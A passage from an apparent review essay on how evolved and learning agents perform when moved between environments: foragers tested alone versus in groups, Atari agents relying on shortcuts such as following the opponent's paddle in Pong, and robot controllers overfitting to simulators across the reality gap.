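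A plausible mechanism is that competitors make trips to the better food less reliable. If all three agents head for black items, one will often find its target already eaten. Suppose rivals take the black item on 40% of trips and leave grey items alone. A trip to black then gives a refill 60% of the time, less than the 66% for grey food in the condition with P = 0.66. An agent should therefore sometimes go for grey. In the solitary test nobody else can take the black item, so choosing grey loses a third of the possible refills on those trips.

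However, this world resembles the one in which Griffith and Yaeger's agents all crowded into the richer band, because an eaten black item always comes back as a black item. The total supply does not fall, so going for grey would be favoured only if other agents often enough took the items an agent was approaching. Researchers could count how often this happened.

### What the solitary test controls for

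The agents evolved alone serve as native agents because they had always fed without competitors, as in the test. The test layout had two items instead of eight, which was new to both kinds of agent, so novelty alone can't explain a difference in their choices.

When Seth tested the group-evolved agents alone, removing the competitors changed little about what they could sense. The agents had sensors for food and their own battery but not for one another, and bumping into another agent had no effect. However, agents that have to share food might have evolved with lower battery levels, which would make a full battery at the start of a trial less familiar to them. Testing both kinds of agent at several battery levels would show whether this matters.

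Seth tested agents in the conditions where they had evolved and in the solitary choice task, but did not put the solitary-evolved agents into groups of three. So the test can show that the two kinds of agent choose differently, but not that divided choices help in a group. Group-evolved agents might divide their choices only because competition makes fitness scores noisier, which weakens selection against poor choices. If three solitary-evolved agents sharing a patch got less food than three group-evolved ones, that would favour adaptation over weak selection.

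The three agents in a group had the same genes, so selection could have favoured a genotype whose copies kept out of one another's way. The ideal free distribution, by contrast, assumes that every forager does the best it can for itself. Experiments with groups of unrelated agents would show whether divided choices evolve without this common interest.

### A hand-written rule in crowds and alone

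In a separate line of work, including his thesis and a 2002 conference paper, Seth wrote the decision rule himself. The version in the 2007 article, ω-sampling, is a heuristic for choosing between two patches, with two adjustable numbers, ε and γ. A genetic algorithm, which applies variation and selection to lists of numbers, could tune ε and γ but not change the form of the rule.

Seth placed 100 foragers using this rule in a world with two patches and compared their final distribution with the ideal free distribution. He did this for nine ways of dividing the food and for two levels of interference, m = 1 and m = 0.3. Then he tested single foragers for 1,000 steps under four reward schedules.

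If ε and γ are tuned separately for each condition, good results in several conditions show that the same form of rule can work in all of them, but not that a particular agent could do well when moved from one to another. In Seth's tuning, ε evolved to 0.061 and γ to 0.21 under strong interference, while ε evolved to 0.040 and γ to 0.65 under weak interference. As a control, he also ran the analysis with ε fixed at 0.052 and γ at 0.427. He reports that the results were the same with either method and were robust to changes in the fixed values. The control is closer to a transfer test because the forager keeps the same values throughout, though those values did not come from a single evolved agent.

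According to *Introduction to Part I: Rational and Optimal Decision Making* (2011), the simple rules that lead to optimal foraging among competitors also lead individual foragers to obey the matching law, a finding it links to ecological rationality. Obeying the law reduces a lone forager's rewards on some reinforcement schedules but not others.

| Schedule | How the options pay | Best behaviour alone | Cost of obeying the law |
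|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | A fixed amount per visit | Always choose the richer option | None, if the forager settles on the richer option |
| Two ratio options | The full reward, with a fixed probability per visit | Always choose the richer option | None, if the forager settles on the richer option |
| Two interval options | The full reward, but only after a delay since the last one | Visit both as rewards become available | Usually small |
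| One interval, one ratio | One option of each kind | Mostly the ratio option, with well-timed visits to the other | A loss |

With two interval options, even a lone forager can collect more by dividing its visits. In Seth's version, an option with a food share of 0.7 takes about six steps to become ready again, and one with a share of 0.3 takes about 14. A forager that stays at the first collects a reward about every six steps. If it also visits the second whenever a reward is ready there, it can collect up to 43% more.

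On the mixed schedule, by contrast, obeying the matching law can reduce a forager's rewards. Suppose the interval option is ready every ten steps and the ratio option gives a reward on half of all visits. The best forager visits the interval option once every ten steps and collects an average of 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 rewards in that time. To obey the matching law while using both options, a forager must have the same success rate at each, so half its visits to the interval option must fail. It then averages only five rewards in ten steps, as many as it would get by ignoring the interval option.

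So a lone forager can obey the matching law without making a mistake. On the first two schedules, a forager that divided its choices in proportion to the value of the options would lose food, but it would also be violating the matching law. Its intake on each schedule, compared with the best possible intake, is therefore better evidence of an error than how closely its choices fit the matching equation.

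### Navigating in a crowd

Fischer, Mostaghim and Albantakis (2020) moved agents between group sizes much more systematically in *How cognitive and environmental constraints influence the reliability of simulated animats in groups*. Their agents, which they call animats, had to travel back and forth between two rooms. Each animat earned one point for each pass through the gate, up to four in a trial, and lost 0.075 points for each collision with another animat, so it would take 54 collisions to cancel out a perfect score.

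The animats had small brains made of binary units, with one sensor for walls and one for other animats. They evolved for 10,000 generations in groups of a fixed size (1, 18, 36, 54 or 72) or a size that varied at random. All the animats in a group had the same genes. Fischer and colleagues ran 30 simulations for each setup and tested the best genotype from each in groups of 1 to 72.

Animats evolved alone reached the highest scores in their own environment, and many found an optimal solution. They were also the only ones that failed to generalise across group sizes, presumably because they had never needed to avoid collisions. A high score in the training environment went with a high average score across test sizes in every group-size setup except theirs.

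Most of this failure occurs because a crowd presents a problem that a solitary animat has never met. But one test also shows an effect of unfamiliar inputs. It removed the collision penalty and let animats pass through one another, so others could affect an animat only by setting off its sensor. Animats evolved alone did well in this test, but their scores fell as the group grew, while the scores of animats evolved among 35 others without a penalty did not. The likely reason is that the solitary animats' sensor for others had never fired during evolution, so selection had not shaped how their brains responded to it.

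The best comparison for foragers moved from a group to solitude is between animats evolved in fixed groups of 36 and those evolved in groups of varying size. The two did about equally well in large test groups, but the fixed-group animats did worse in smaller ones. They were also less likely to keep moving when they sensed nothing, which would be a handicap in a nearly empty room. Their average score across all group sizes was still only slightly lower, so evolving in a moderately crowded world had prepared them for most other group sizes.

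Removing companions hurt performance more clearly when the walls changed too. All the animats did poorly in new layouts, including two with four rooms. But animats that had evolved with a collision penalty, or with a rule that stopped them from sharing a position, scored higher in these layouts when there were more of them. Fischer and colleagues suggest that they may have used one another for orientation or guidance. If so, they relied on a shortcut, and an animat tested alone would lose that cue along with its competitors. Replacing the companions with randomly moving objects would test this, because the objects would trigger the same sensor without providing guidance.

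Better sensors improved reliability more than larger brains did. Animats with sensors for walls and for other animats on three sides had the highest scores in most tests, although their brains were the least complex by the study's measures. Doubling the number of memory units did not improve performance. Animats that could sense only walls never did well, which suggests that information about other agents was essential in this task, unlike in Seth's.

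In *Evolution of collective behavior from individually optimized chemotactic agents*, Takata, Tang and colleagues (2026) evolved single agents to follow chemical gradients and then placed copies of them in groups. Agents from later stages of evolution still did well individually, but their groups did worse than groups from earlier stages. Continued selection on solitary performance had therefore made the agents less suited to groups. An equivalent test of Seth's claim would take agents evolved in groups, from several points in their evolution, and check whether they choose worse alone as they get better at feeding together.

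### Is competition the cause of matching?

These simulations make it plausible that adapting to a group can leave an individual with poor habits when alone, but they do not show that this is why animals match. Dividing choices can also be worthwhile when food takes time to renew, as in the example with two interval options, and solitary animals encounter such food too. Brennan and Lo's model produces matching from shared weather risk, without any competition for food. In the simulations in Kubanek's *Matching provides efficient decisions* (2024), matching brought high or nearly optimal rewards across a wide range of choices, and the decision-maker had to evaluate the options only once. Animals might therefore match because the rule takes little effort and usually works, whether or not they have competitors.

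If solitary errors are left over from sharing food, they should be larger in foragers that evolved under stronger interference, a prediction that could distinguish the competition account from others. In the example with 30 foragers, a lone forager that kept the group's two-to-one division would lose 17% of its possible intake. One that kept the division suited to weaker interference (m = 0.3) would spend about 91% of its time at the richer patch and lose less than 5%. Researchers could evolve foragers at several levels of interference, with food that either renews slowly or is always available, and test them all alone. If matching depended mainly on how the food renewed, and evolved as readily in solitary foragers as in groups, the explanation would not need competition.

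## Game-playing agents tested on easier versions of their games

Animats that navigated better when others were present may have been using them as guides, but that experiment could not separate guidance from the effect of presence alone. Researchers have come close to separating the two in the video game Pong, where they found agents that located the ball by watching the opponent's paddle. These agents failed when the opponent stopped moving, even though this made the game easier.

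The Pong result is part of a larger study in which Blüml and colleagues tested agents on simplified Atari games. All the agents learned by reinforcement learning rather than evolution, so the study applies to evolved agents only to the extent that selecting for game score favours the same shortcuts.

### The case for easier tests

Suppose an experimenter doubles the speed of the ball in Pong. An agent that tracks the ball perfectly may still miss it, because its paddle can't reach it in time. A lower score would therefore not show that the agent had learned the wrong rule.

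If an agent tracks the ball, it should score at least as well against a weaker opponent, so a collapse in its score suggests that it wasn't tracking the ball. Blüml and colleagues tested simplified games for this reason, but the inference holds only if the agent can still interpret the altered image.

### Changing a game through its memory

*HackAtari* (2024) introduced the software a year before the study. An Atari 2600 game keeps its current state, such as the position of each car, in 128 bytes of memory. HackAtari can stop a car, for example, by repeatedly writing the same position into the byte that stores it. The original program still draws the picture, so the car looks the same but no longer moves.

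This method can change only what the game stores in memory. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, give the example of Kangaroo, where HackAtari can keep the monkeys from appearing but can't move the ladders. They note that most HackAtari changes disable something in the game, which suits a study of simplification. JAXtari avoids the restriction by rebuilding the games in code that researchers can edit directly.

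### Pong with an opponent that stops

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found the Pong shortcut in agents whose decisions people can read. Their paper, *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describes agents called SCoBots that choose their actions in three stages. The first stage lists the objects on the screen and their positions, the second calculates relations between them, such as distances and speeds, and the third uses a decision tree to pick an action. The tree for a Pong agent showed that it compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

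This works because the opponent follows the ball with only a small delay, so the correlation between their heights is above 0.99. At exactly 0.99, predicting the ball's height from the paddle's leaves an error of

√(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 0.14

times the spread of the ball's height. If that spread is 40 pixels, the typical error is about 6 pixels, and a paddle 16 pixels tall will usually still reach the ball. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may even be the more reliable thing to watch.

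In the altered game, the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. Suppose it hits the ball at height 50 and the ball reaches the agent's side at height 110. In the original game, the opponent keeps following the ball and also ends up near 110, so an agent that lines up with the opponent returns the ball. In the altered game, the opponent stays at 50, so the same agent waits there and misses. A player who watches the ball has an easier time than in the original game, because the opponent is out of position when it starts its next move.

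Delfosse and colleagues also tested a version with an invisible opponent that keeps playing. Both the SCoBots and ordinary deep networks trained on the original game fell to the level of random play, but this may be partly because a missing paddle is an unfamiliar input. The version with the stopped opponent is a better test of the shortcut, because it leaves every object visible and changes only how the position of the opponent's paddle relates to the ball's.

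The researchers found even stronger evidence when they removed the opponent from the list of objects that SCoBots could use. The agents then played well in both the original and the invisible version. This shows that the invisible version contained enough information to play well, and that the agents could have used a rule based on the ball from the start. Nobody can read the rule inside an ordinary deep network in the same way, so the evidence that those agents used the same cue is less direct.

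Importance maps, which mark the parts of a picture that influence a network's choice, would not have exposed the problem. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would also expect for a sensible player.

### Freeway with stopped cars

One altered version of Freeway stops all the cars, and another stops them at the edge of the screen. In the first, a stopped car could block the chicken, which moves only up and down. In the second, the road is clear, so an agent only has to keep pressing "up". Yet Blüml and colleagues list crossing a road with no moving traffic among the simple tasks that agents fail.

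The cause is less clear than in Pong. An agent may have learned to move just after a car passes, in which case it could wait forever when the cars are stopped. But such agents often receive several successive frames at once to detect motion, and a road where nothing moves may just be an unfamiliar input. Slowing the cars in small steps would help distinguish these explanations. If the agent is waiting for cars to pass, it should cross less often as the traffic slows, well before the cars stop.

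### Results across 15 games

Blüml and colleagues trained each agent only on the original game and then tested it on altered versions. The agents included SCoBots, which work from lists of objects, and agents trained with IMPALA, a reinforcement-learning method that gathers experience from many copies of a game at once. They scaled results to human play and measured losses with their performance-change formula, which subtracts the score of random play.

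IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. One of the ten, Bowling, appears to pass the halfway mark only because the performance measure subtracts the score of random play. If a hypothetical agent's score falls from 60 to 40 while random play earns 25 in both versions, the raw score falls by a third, but the part above random play falls from 35 to 15, a loss of 57%. Subtracting random play is reasonable, but it makes the count of 10 depend partly on the formula.

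The count doesn't account for changes in the best achievable score, so it can hide a decline, as in Asterix, or exaggerate one. It may exaggerate the decline in Kangaroo, where removing the monkeys also removes the points for punching them. Delfosse and colleagues found that ordinary agents reached fairly high scores in the original Kangaroo without completing the level, while SCoBots that received an extra reward for approaching the joey completed it. Agents may therefore lose points in the version without monkeys because their reward encouraged the wrong goal, rather than because a cue misled them.

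SCoBots' performance dropped the least. They receive objects and positions instead of pixels, so they have less opportunity to rely on incidental visual details. But they can still learn some shortcuts. In Pong, they relied on the opponent's position until it was removed from their list of objects.

### Human players as a control

Blüml and colleagues also tested people to check that the altered games were easier. The main text gives the number of participants as 134, but the appendix reports that 160 people completed the experiment and 128 were included in the analysis, so the figure for the analysed sample should be 128.

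Human scores fell in only two games, one of them the Ms. Pac-Man version with a new maze. For those two, a drop in an agent's score could mean that the game got harder. Human scores did not fall in at least eight of the ten games on which IMPALA lost more than half its performance.

This control is weakened because everyone played the original game first and so had more practice by the time they reached the altered one. If practice raises scores by 10% and a change lowers them by 5%, the altered version will look easier although it is harder. Having half the participants start with the altered game would correct for this. The problem matters little for Pong with a weaker opponent or a road without traffic, which are obviously easier, but it matters for changes whose effect is harder to judge.

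People were also warned what would change, for example that the opponent would stop moving, while the agents had to cope with the change unprepared. The warning is acceptable if the purpose is to find out whether a good score is possible in the altered game, but it matters for the paper's broader claim, made in its title, that these agents are not even close to human intelligence. People can also keep learning while they play the altered game, whereas the agents' training had ended.

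Human players bring a lot of knowledge to any game. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) altered a game so that some of this knowledge no longer helped, and people took more than 20 minutes to solve it instead of about 2. Knowing that objects matter and that things that look alike behave alike was especially important. Someone new to Pong already knows that a ball bounces off a paddle and that the opponent's position is not the target.

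A Pong agent learns only from the game, and in the original game the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost always at the same height. Following either one earns nearly the same score, so more practice would do little to teach the agent to follow the ball instead of the paddle. This explains the agent's failure, but following the paddle is still the wrong rule if the task is to play Pong against any opponent. Comparisons between the agent and people, however, reflect what each player knew beforehand as much as how well each one learns.

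### Unfamiliar pictures and hand-picked variants

Agents can fail on a game that people would consider unchanged. In the JAXtari study, Delfosse and colleagues note that small implementation differences prevent agents from transferring directly between the original Atari games and the rebuilt versions, although agents trained on either version learn at similar rates and find some of the same shortcuts. Failure in a simplified game is therefore not enough to show that an agent relied on a particular shortcut.

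They trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, on 15 rebuilt games, with three training runs per game. They then tested the agents on altered versions without further training. Performance fell in most combinations of game and change, including some that simplified the game and some that only swapped the images of objects. The drops after image swaps support the view that these agents are brittle, but they also make the drops in easier games harder to interpret, because some of the loss may come from how the game looks. Comparing each simplification with a purely visual change to the same game would help estimate how much.

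The study also cites the absolute change, which stayed well above zero, as a sign of consistent collapse. That measure can't be negative, and it counts improvements and random variation along with losses. The signed change, which was mostly negative, is better evidence of collapse.

Another difficulty is how the researchers chose the variants. In the comparison with people, Blüml and colleagues used changes on which most agents had already lost performance. Selecting them this way can make failure look more common than it is. Suppose each game has five possible simplifications, and an agent has a 30% chance of failing badly on any one of them, independently of the rest. The chance that it fails on at least one is

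1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

An experimenter who picked the most damaging change for each game would then find bad failures in about 12 of 15 games, although the agent copes with 70% of all simplifications. The contrast with people therefore can't show how often an agent would fail on an easier game chosen at random. This doesn't undermine the finding that such failures exist, or the analysis of Pong. The JAXtari study partly answers the concern by testing a broader set of changes, but it mixes simplifications with other kinds of changes.

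Delfosse and colleagues accept that not every modification is a meaningful test of generalisation, because some change the goal, the difficulty or the best strategy. They recommend reporting results separately for changes to visuals, game mechanics and reward, for simplifications, and for harder variants. That would keep a case like Kangaroo from being counted as the same kind of failure as Pong.

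Their software also makes native agents practical to train. Training on 100 million steps takes less than an hour on one graphics processor when the agent sees pixels, and less than 17 minutes when it receives a list of objects. With 15 games, five variants of each and three runs per variant, researchers would need 225 native agents. Training them one after another would take less than ten days with pixels and less than three with objects. Native agents would show what the same learning method can achieve in each variant, whereas human players bring a lifetime of other experience.

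### Evolved players of video games

Researchers were evolving game players before most of the agents in these tests existed. *Rolling Horizon NEAT for General Video Game Playing* (2020) describes an earlier system that detected objects on the screen and evolved networks to play Asterix and Freeway, using the game score as fitness. But the survey *Neuroevolution in Games* (2014) reports that almost all the work it covered used a single game as a testbed.

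The test of evolved players closest to the HackAtari test changed how games looked without making them easier. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) evolved agents for CarRacing, where a car must follow a winding road, and DoomTakeCover, where the player dodges fireballs. Each agent divided the screen into 529 overlapping patches, picked the ten it rated most important, and passed only their positions to a small network that chose the action. In CarRacing, fitness was the average score over 16 runs.

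A trained agent played 100 episodes in each altered version of CarRacing, as did three agents from earlier work. The game generates new roads at random, so memorised roads cannot explain the differences.

| Agent | How it was trained | Original | New colours | Black bars at the sides | Red blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-patch agent | Evolution | 914 | 866 | 900 | 898 |
| Large network | Evolution | 859 | 442 | 675 | 833 |
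| PPO agent | Reinforcement learning | 865 | 505 | 615 | 855 |
| World model | Image model trained separately, evolved controller | 901 | 655 | 166 | 446 |

The large evolved network and the PPO agent started at about the same level and averaged almost the same score across the three altered versions (650 and 658), so evolution alone did not protect against the changes in this comparison. The ten-patch agent averaged 888, probably because its design left out most of the picture. This resembles the SCoBots' advantage, although the ten-patch agent learned which parts of the picture to use, while people chose which objects SCoBots could see. The table covers only one trained agent of each kind, so it doesn't measure how much separate evolutionary runs would differ.

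Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose changes that suit their method and did not alter the important objects. When they added a second road beside the real one, the agent crossed over and drove on it. When they replaced the background with a video, the agent stopped and looked at a cat in the video.

With random noise as the background, the agent's score fell from 914 to −58, a drop of 972 points. An agent that evolved in the noise from the start, also with ten patches, scored 577, which is 635 points higher than the transferred agent. The remaining 337 points, about a third of the drop, arose because the noisy game was harder for this kind of agent. Even the agent that evolved in the noise looked at the noise instead of the road, which suggests that 577 is well short of the best possible score.

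None of these changes made the game easier, but the agents' habits suggest some that would. The cars always drive anticlockwise, and the ten-patch agent looks mostly at the left side of the road. Testing it on a straight road, which would be easier for a human driver, would show whether it depends on left-hand bends. In DoomTakeCover, the agent also watches a portrait at the bottom of the screen, and Tang and colleagues suspect that it uses the portrait as a fixed point to judge the fireballs' distance. An experimenter could hide the portrait and slow the fireballs, separately and together. Removing the fireballs would be a poor test, because the score is the time survived and even an agent acting at random would survive to the end.

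Pong would be the most direct test of whether evolved agents use the same shortcut. Researchers could evolve players in many separate runs, with the positions of the ball and both paddles as inputs, and then test them in an easier version where the opponent stops moving after each return. Since following the ball and following the paddle earn nearly the same score in the original game, which rule evolves could depend on chance. Some populations might play the easier game perfectly while others with the same training fitness missed almost every ball.

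## Robots and grid-world agents: from simple environments to richer ones

Unlike the game players, evolved robots usually move from a simpler environment to a richer one. They evolve in a computer simulation, which leaves out most of what happens in a real room, and then have to do the same job in that room, where many do it worse. Roboticists call the difference between simulation and reality the reality gap. Their experiments can help show whether agents fail because a new environment is more complex or just because it is different. If a difference is enough, agents should also fail in simpler environments.

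### Why simulators mislead evolution

Researchers evolve robots in simulation mainly to save time. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) cites an experiment in which a physical Khepera, a small wheeled robot, evolved to move around without hitting things. The 100 generations took 39 minutes each, or 65 hours in total. A simulator can run much faster, and simulated robots do not break down.

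But no simulator copies the world perfectly. It leaves things out, models the rest inaccurately, and includes details the programmer had to make up. Suppose a real sensor returns values from 0 to 13 when it points at a dark wall, but the programmer makes the simulated sensor return 7 every time. A controller (the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements) could then evolve to recognise walls by the number 7. This shortcut would fail on the real robot because the controller has overfitted to a setting in the simulator.

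### Minimal simulations

Jakobi's remedy is to make the simulator unreliable wherever it is inaccurate. The designer first lists the few features of the robot and its surroundings that are enough for the task, which Jakobi calls the base set. All other features of the simulator vary widely and randomly between trials. A controller that relies on any of these features does well in some trials and badly in others. Fitness is averaged over several trials, so selection favours controllers that ignore these features. The base set also varies, but only slightly, so that controllers evolve to tolerate small errors in the model.

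The variation has to come between trials. In earlier experiments, Jakobi and two colleagues added the same extra noise to every trial. Controllers evolved to use that noise, then failed on the real robot, which had less of it.

The first test was a T-shaped maze. A Khepera robot passed a light on one side of a corridor and had to turn towards that side at the junction. The simulator had about 300 lines of code and did not model the junction. When the robot reached the end of one straight corridor, the program moved it to the middle of another, facing the wall. This left a solid wall behind the robot, where a real maze has the opening the robot came through. Jakobi therefore made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. The width and length of the corridors, the robot's starting angle and the length of the lit section also varied.

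Evolution in simulation took about 1,000 generations and four hours. The same number of trials on a real robot would have taken more than 17 months. Jakobi tested one of the evolved networks in a real maze, and it turned the correct way in all 60 trials. A third of these trials used a corridor 11 cm wide, although the simulated corridors had never been narrower than 13 cm.

In the second, harder test, a robot with a camera had to move towards a white triangle and ignore a white square, under lamps that flashed at different rates. The simulator specified brightness only for pixels pointing at a shape (14 to 15) or a black wall (0 to 13). Pixels pointing at the floor or ceiling could have any value, so controllers had to ignore them. The evolved network reached the triangle in 98 of 100 trials with the triangle on the right and 97 of 100 with it on the left. One of the five failures happened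 when Jakobi blocked the light while the robot's rails were being polished, and in three others the robot ran out of time.

Earlier controllers for this task had evolved on the robot itself, so they did not have to transfer from simulation, but they succeeded only about 80% of the time within a narrow range of lighting and failed completely under the flashing lamps. A crude simulator with varied lighting therefore produced better controllers than a real room with steady lighting. However, Jakobi also changed the type of network and the evolutionary algorithm, and did not test controllers evolved in the same simulators without the variation. The experiments show that the method can work, but not how much of its success came from the variation.

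The change of network also shows that too much variation can prevent good controllers from evolving. Jakobi first tried the earlier type of network, but run after run failed to produce a reliable controller, apparently because those networks couldn't handle so much uncertainty.

A minimal simulation contains fewer features than the real world but varies more than any one room. When Jakobi's robots moved from simulation to the real world, their environment therefore became simpler in one respect, because it varied less.

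### Overdesign

If evolution fits controllers to the peculiarities of a simulator, evolving them for longer should eventually make them worse on real robots. Birattari, Delhaisse and colleagues (2016), in *Observing the Effects of Overdesign in the Automatic Design of Control Software*, tested this prediction with a swarm of 20 e-pucks, another small wheeled robot. The robots had to gather on one of two black circles, *a* or *b*, on the floor of an arena of about five square metres. After four minutes, the swarm scored

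F = max(N_a, N_b) / N

where N_a and N_b are the numbers of robots on each circle and N is the total. With 12 robots on one circle and five on the other, the score would be 0.6.

Birattari and colleagues used EvoStick, a standard method for evolving neural networks for robot swarms. Each network had 50 evolving weights and went through ten simulated runs per generation. As in the *Neuroevolution* textbook's loop, the best 20 of 100 networks survived, but the replacements came from mutation alone. The researchers repeated the evolution 30 times, for 256 generations each time, and saved the best network after generations 4, 16, 64 and 256. They then gave each of the 120 saved networks one new run in simulation and one on the robots.

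Between generations 64 and 256, the average score rose in simulation and fell on the robots. Both changes were statistically significant. Birattari and colleagues call this pattern overdesign. Each evolutionary process had used 64,000 simulated runs by generation 64 and used another 192,000 by generation 256.

This is better evidence of overfitting than an ordinary drop between simulation and reality, which might only mean that the task is harder for real robots. The networks from generations 64 and 256 controlled the same robots in the same arena, so a harder task cannot explain why the later ones did worse. The rise in simulation was measured in new runs, so lucky scores during selection cannot explain it. The networks also could not have memorised starting positions, which were random every time. The later networks most likely relied more on features of the simulator that the real arena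 did not share.

The result resembles Takata and colleagues' finding that continued selection on agents acting alone made groups of those agents perform worse. But the result comes from one method and one task, and Birattari and colleagues call it preliminary. They suggest that stopping evolution early could help, but it is hard to know when to stop because the simulated score keeps rising after the real one has started to fall.

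Another option is to restrict what can evolve, since a controller with fewer adjustable parts has fewer ways to fit the simulator's quirks. Birattari and colleagues report that in their group's earlier work, less flexible controllers scored lower than more flexible ones in simulation but higher on robots.

A better evolutionary algorithm doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) compared the most popular and advanced methods for evolving neural networks for robot swarms, including NEAT and two methods, CMA-ES and xNES, that repeatedly adjust the distribution from which they draw new weights. The evolved networks did well in simulation but not on robots. The ranking of the methods in simulation disappeared on the robots, where the more advanced methods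 were no better than EvoStick.

One known flaw in the simulator was that it modelled friction badly. If all the methods use the same faulty simulator, a stronger algorithm may only fit the fault more closely. The result shows that the score in the training simulator is a poor guide to which method to use. The methods may still differ in how well they cope with reality, because a ranking can also disappear when every score falls close to the minimum.

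### A gap between two simulators

Ligot and Birattari (2018), in *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments*, evolved controllers in one simulation model and tested them in another, which they call a pseudo-reality. Performance dropped, and the ranking of controllers could also change, so that one that did better than another in the first model did worse in the second. These results challenge the common explanation that the reality gap occurs because reality is more complex than simulation. If that explanation were correct, the robot experiments would provide little evidence about moves to simpler environments.

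A pseudo-reality can be a simulation that differs from the original only in its noise settings, as in *Iterative improvement in the automatic modular design of robot swarms*. These settings determine how much the sensor readings and wheel speeds vary and how often messages between robots get lost. Changing them was enough to change the performance of the same controllers.

Ligot and Birattari had chosen their pseudo-reality by trial and error to reproduce the drops seen with physical robots. A model chosen this way can show that a drop is possible without extra complexity, but not that such drops are common. In *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, they therefore added an experiment with many pseudo-realities, drawn at random from all around the training model. It confirmed the earlier results, so the drop did not depend on the model they had chosen.

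Drawing models from all around also helps with another problem, which is that a noisier model may simply be harder. Suppose n is the amount of noise in the test, x is the amount a controller has evolved to handle, and

score = 1 − 0.5n − (x − n)²

The term 0.5n is the difficulty that noise causes for every controller, and the last term is the loss from having evolved with a different amount. A controller that evolved at n = 0.3 then gets these scores:

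| Noise in the test | Best possible score | Controller's score | Change from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.91 | +0.06 |
| 0.3 (training) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.71 | −0.14 |

The mismatch leaves the controller's score 0.04 below the best possible score whether the noise goes up or down. With less noise, its score still rises because the task is easier, so the loss is visible only in that comparison. Averaging the two tests cancels out the effects of difficulty and leaves a drop of 0.04.

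An average drop across models that differ from the training model in every direction therefore suggests that controllers do worse because the models are different, not because they are more complex. This assumes that noise makes the task harder at a steady rate. If added noise did more harm at higher levels, the noisier models alone could cause an average drop. Comparing the transferred controllers with ones evolved in the less noisy models, using only those models, would test this.

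Even so, a performance gap can evidently arise without added complexity. Many changes to an environment can hurt an agent that evolved without them, including changes that remove something.

Pseudo-realities can also be used to predict how well controllers will work on robots. Kegeleirs and Birattari (2025) explain in *Towards applied swarm robotics* that a controller that still works in a second simulator is more likely to work on a robot than one that doesn't. *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* compares these kinds of predictions with robot results for 1,021 controllers. In a doctoral thesis, Ligot reports that predictions from pseudo-realities are more accurate than those from current practice. But Kegeleirs and Birattari warn that testing in a pseudo-reality can't guarantee that a controller will work in the real world.

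### Walkers on flat and rough ground

Jakobi's method relies on variety in training, but work with simulated walkers shows that variety can also have drawbacks. In *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-ended Environment*, Stensby, Ellefsen and Glette (2021) evolved the neural networks and leg sizes of two-legged walkers, which earned points for moving forward and lost points for using force or falling. They used three kinds of training, with ten runs of each and the same number of evaluations per run.

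The first group evolved only on flat ground. The second rotated through five courses, spending five generations on each. One course was flat, and the others had pits, rough terrain, stumps or stairs. These obstacles became harder whenever a walker scored 150 on them. The third group used POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), an algorithm that evolves the courses as well as the walkers. It keeps new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and copies walkers to another course if they outperform the walkers already there.

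Stensby and colleagues then tested all the walkers on 50 courses at five levels of difficulty, from flat ground to courses with large pits, tall stumps and very rough terrain. The rotating group did worse than the other two groups on flat ground (p < 0.0001). The three groups were about equal on the next level, and the rotating group did best on the hardest level (p < 0.0001).

All the groups scored lower on harder courses, so a walker from the rotating group would have no positive raw gap if it moved from a hard course to a flat one. It would still have a transfer cost, because the native walkers, which had evolved only on flat ground, did better there than the rotating group.

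The rotation included a flat course, so unfamiliar ground doesn't explain the difference. Stensby and colleagues suggest that these walkers evolved a careful gait because failing on one of the five courses could eliminate them. A careful gait is slow, which lowers the score on a course without obstacles. The rotating group also spent only a fifth of its generations on flat ground, so some of the difference may come from less practice there. Because the legs evolved too, the experiment can't separate the effect of a cautious controller from that of a body built for obstacles. Testing each group's controllers in the same body wouldn't settle this, because each controller had adapted to its own legs.

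### One body or many

Triebold and Yaman (2023), in *Evolving generalist controllers to handle a wide range of morphological variations*, varied the body and kept the ground the same. For each of four tasks, they evolved controllers on 1, 16, 25, 49 or 64 versions of a simulated body, with 30 runs for each number of versions. In CartPole, where the controller moves a cart to balance a pole, the versions differed in the pole's length and mass. In the other three tasks, where the controller made a two-legged or four-legged body walk, they differed in leg size. The controllers received no information about which body they had.

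Maps of 100 bodies for Bipedal Walker, one of the two-legged tasks, compare a controller that evolved on a single body with one that evolved on many. The first did well on bodies much like its own and poorly on most others, while the second handled a wide range. Results from two other tasks with larger test sets measure this trade-off, using average scores for the original body and median scores for the full test set.

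| Task | Original body, evolved on 1 | Original body, evolved on 64 | Full test set, evolved on 1 | Full test set, evolved on 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 1,482 | 562 | 132 | 1,507 |
| Walker2D (two legs) | 2,420 | 843 | 203 | 729 |

In both tasks, the controllers that evolved on 64 bodies lost about two thirds of the score on the original body. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how often the body changes. Suppose a robot has its original body for part of its working life and a typical body from the test set for the remaining share q. In Ant, variety costs 920 points on the original body and gains 1,375 on the others, so it pays if

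1,375q > 920(1 − q)

or when q is above about 0.40. In Walker2D, where the cost is 1,577 and the gain 526, q has to be above 0.75.

All the controllers were tested on the same set of bodies, which included some that certain controllers had trained on. This overlap can't explain the whole benefit of training on more bodies. In CartPole, controllers trained on 64 bodies handled an average of 224 of the 324 test bodies well enough, compared with 121 for controllers trained on one body. Even if the 224 included all 64 training bodies, the other 160 were new. CartPole is also the clearest case because one controller handled the whole range. In Ant and many runs of Bipedal Walker, Triebold and Yaman's algorithm divided the bodies among several controllers when one couldn't manage them all.

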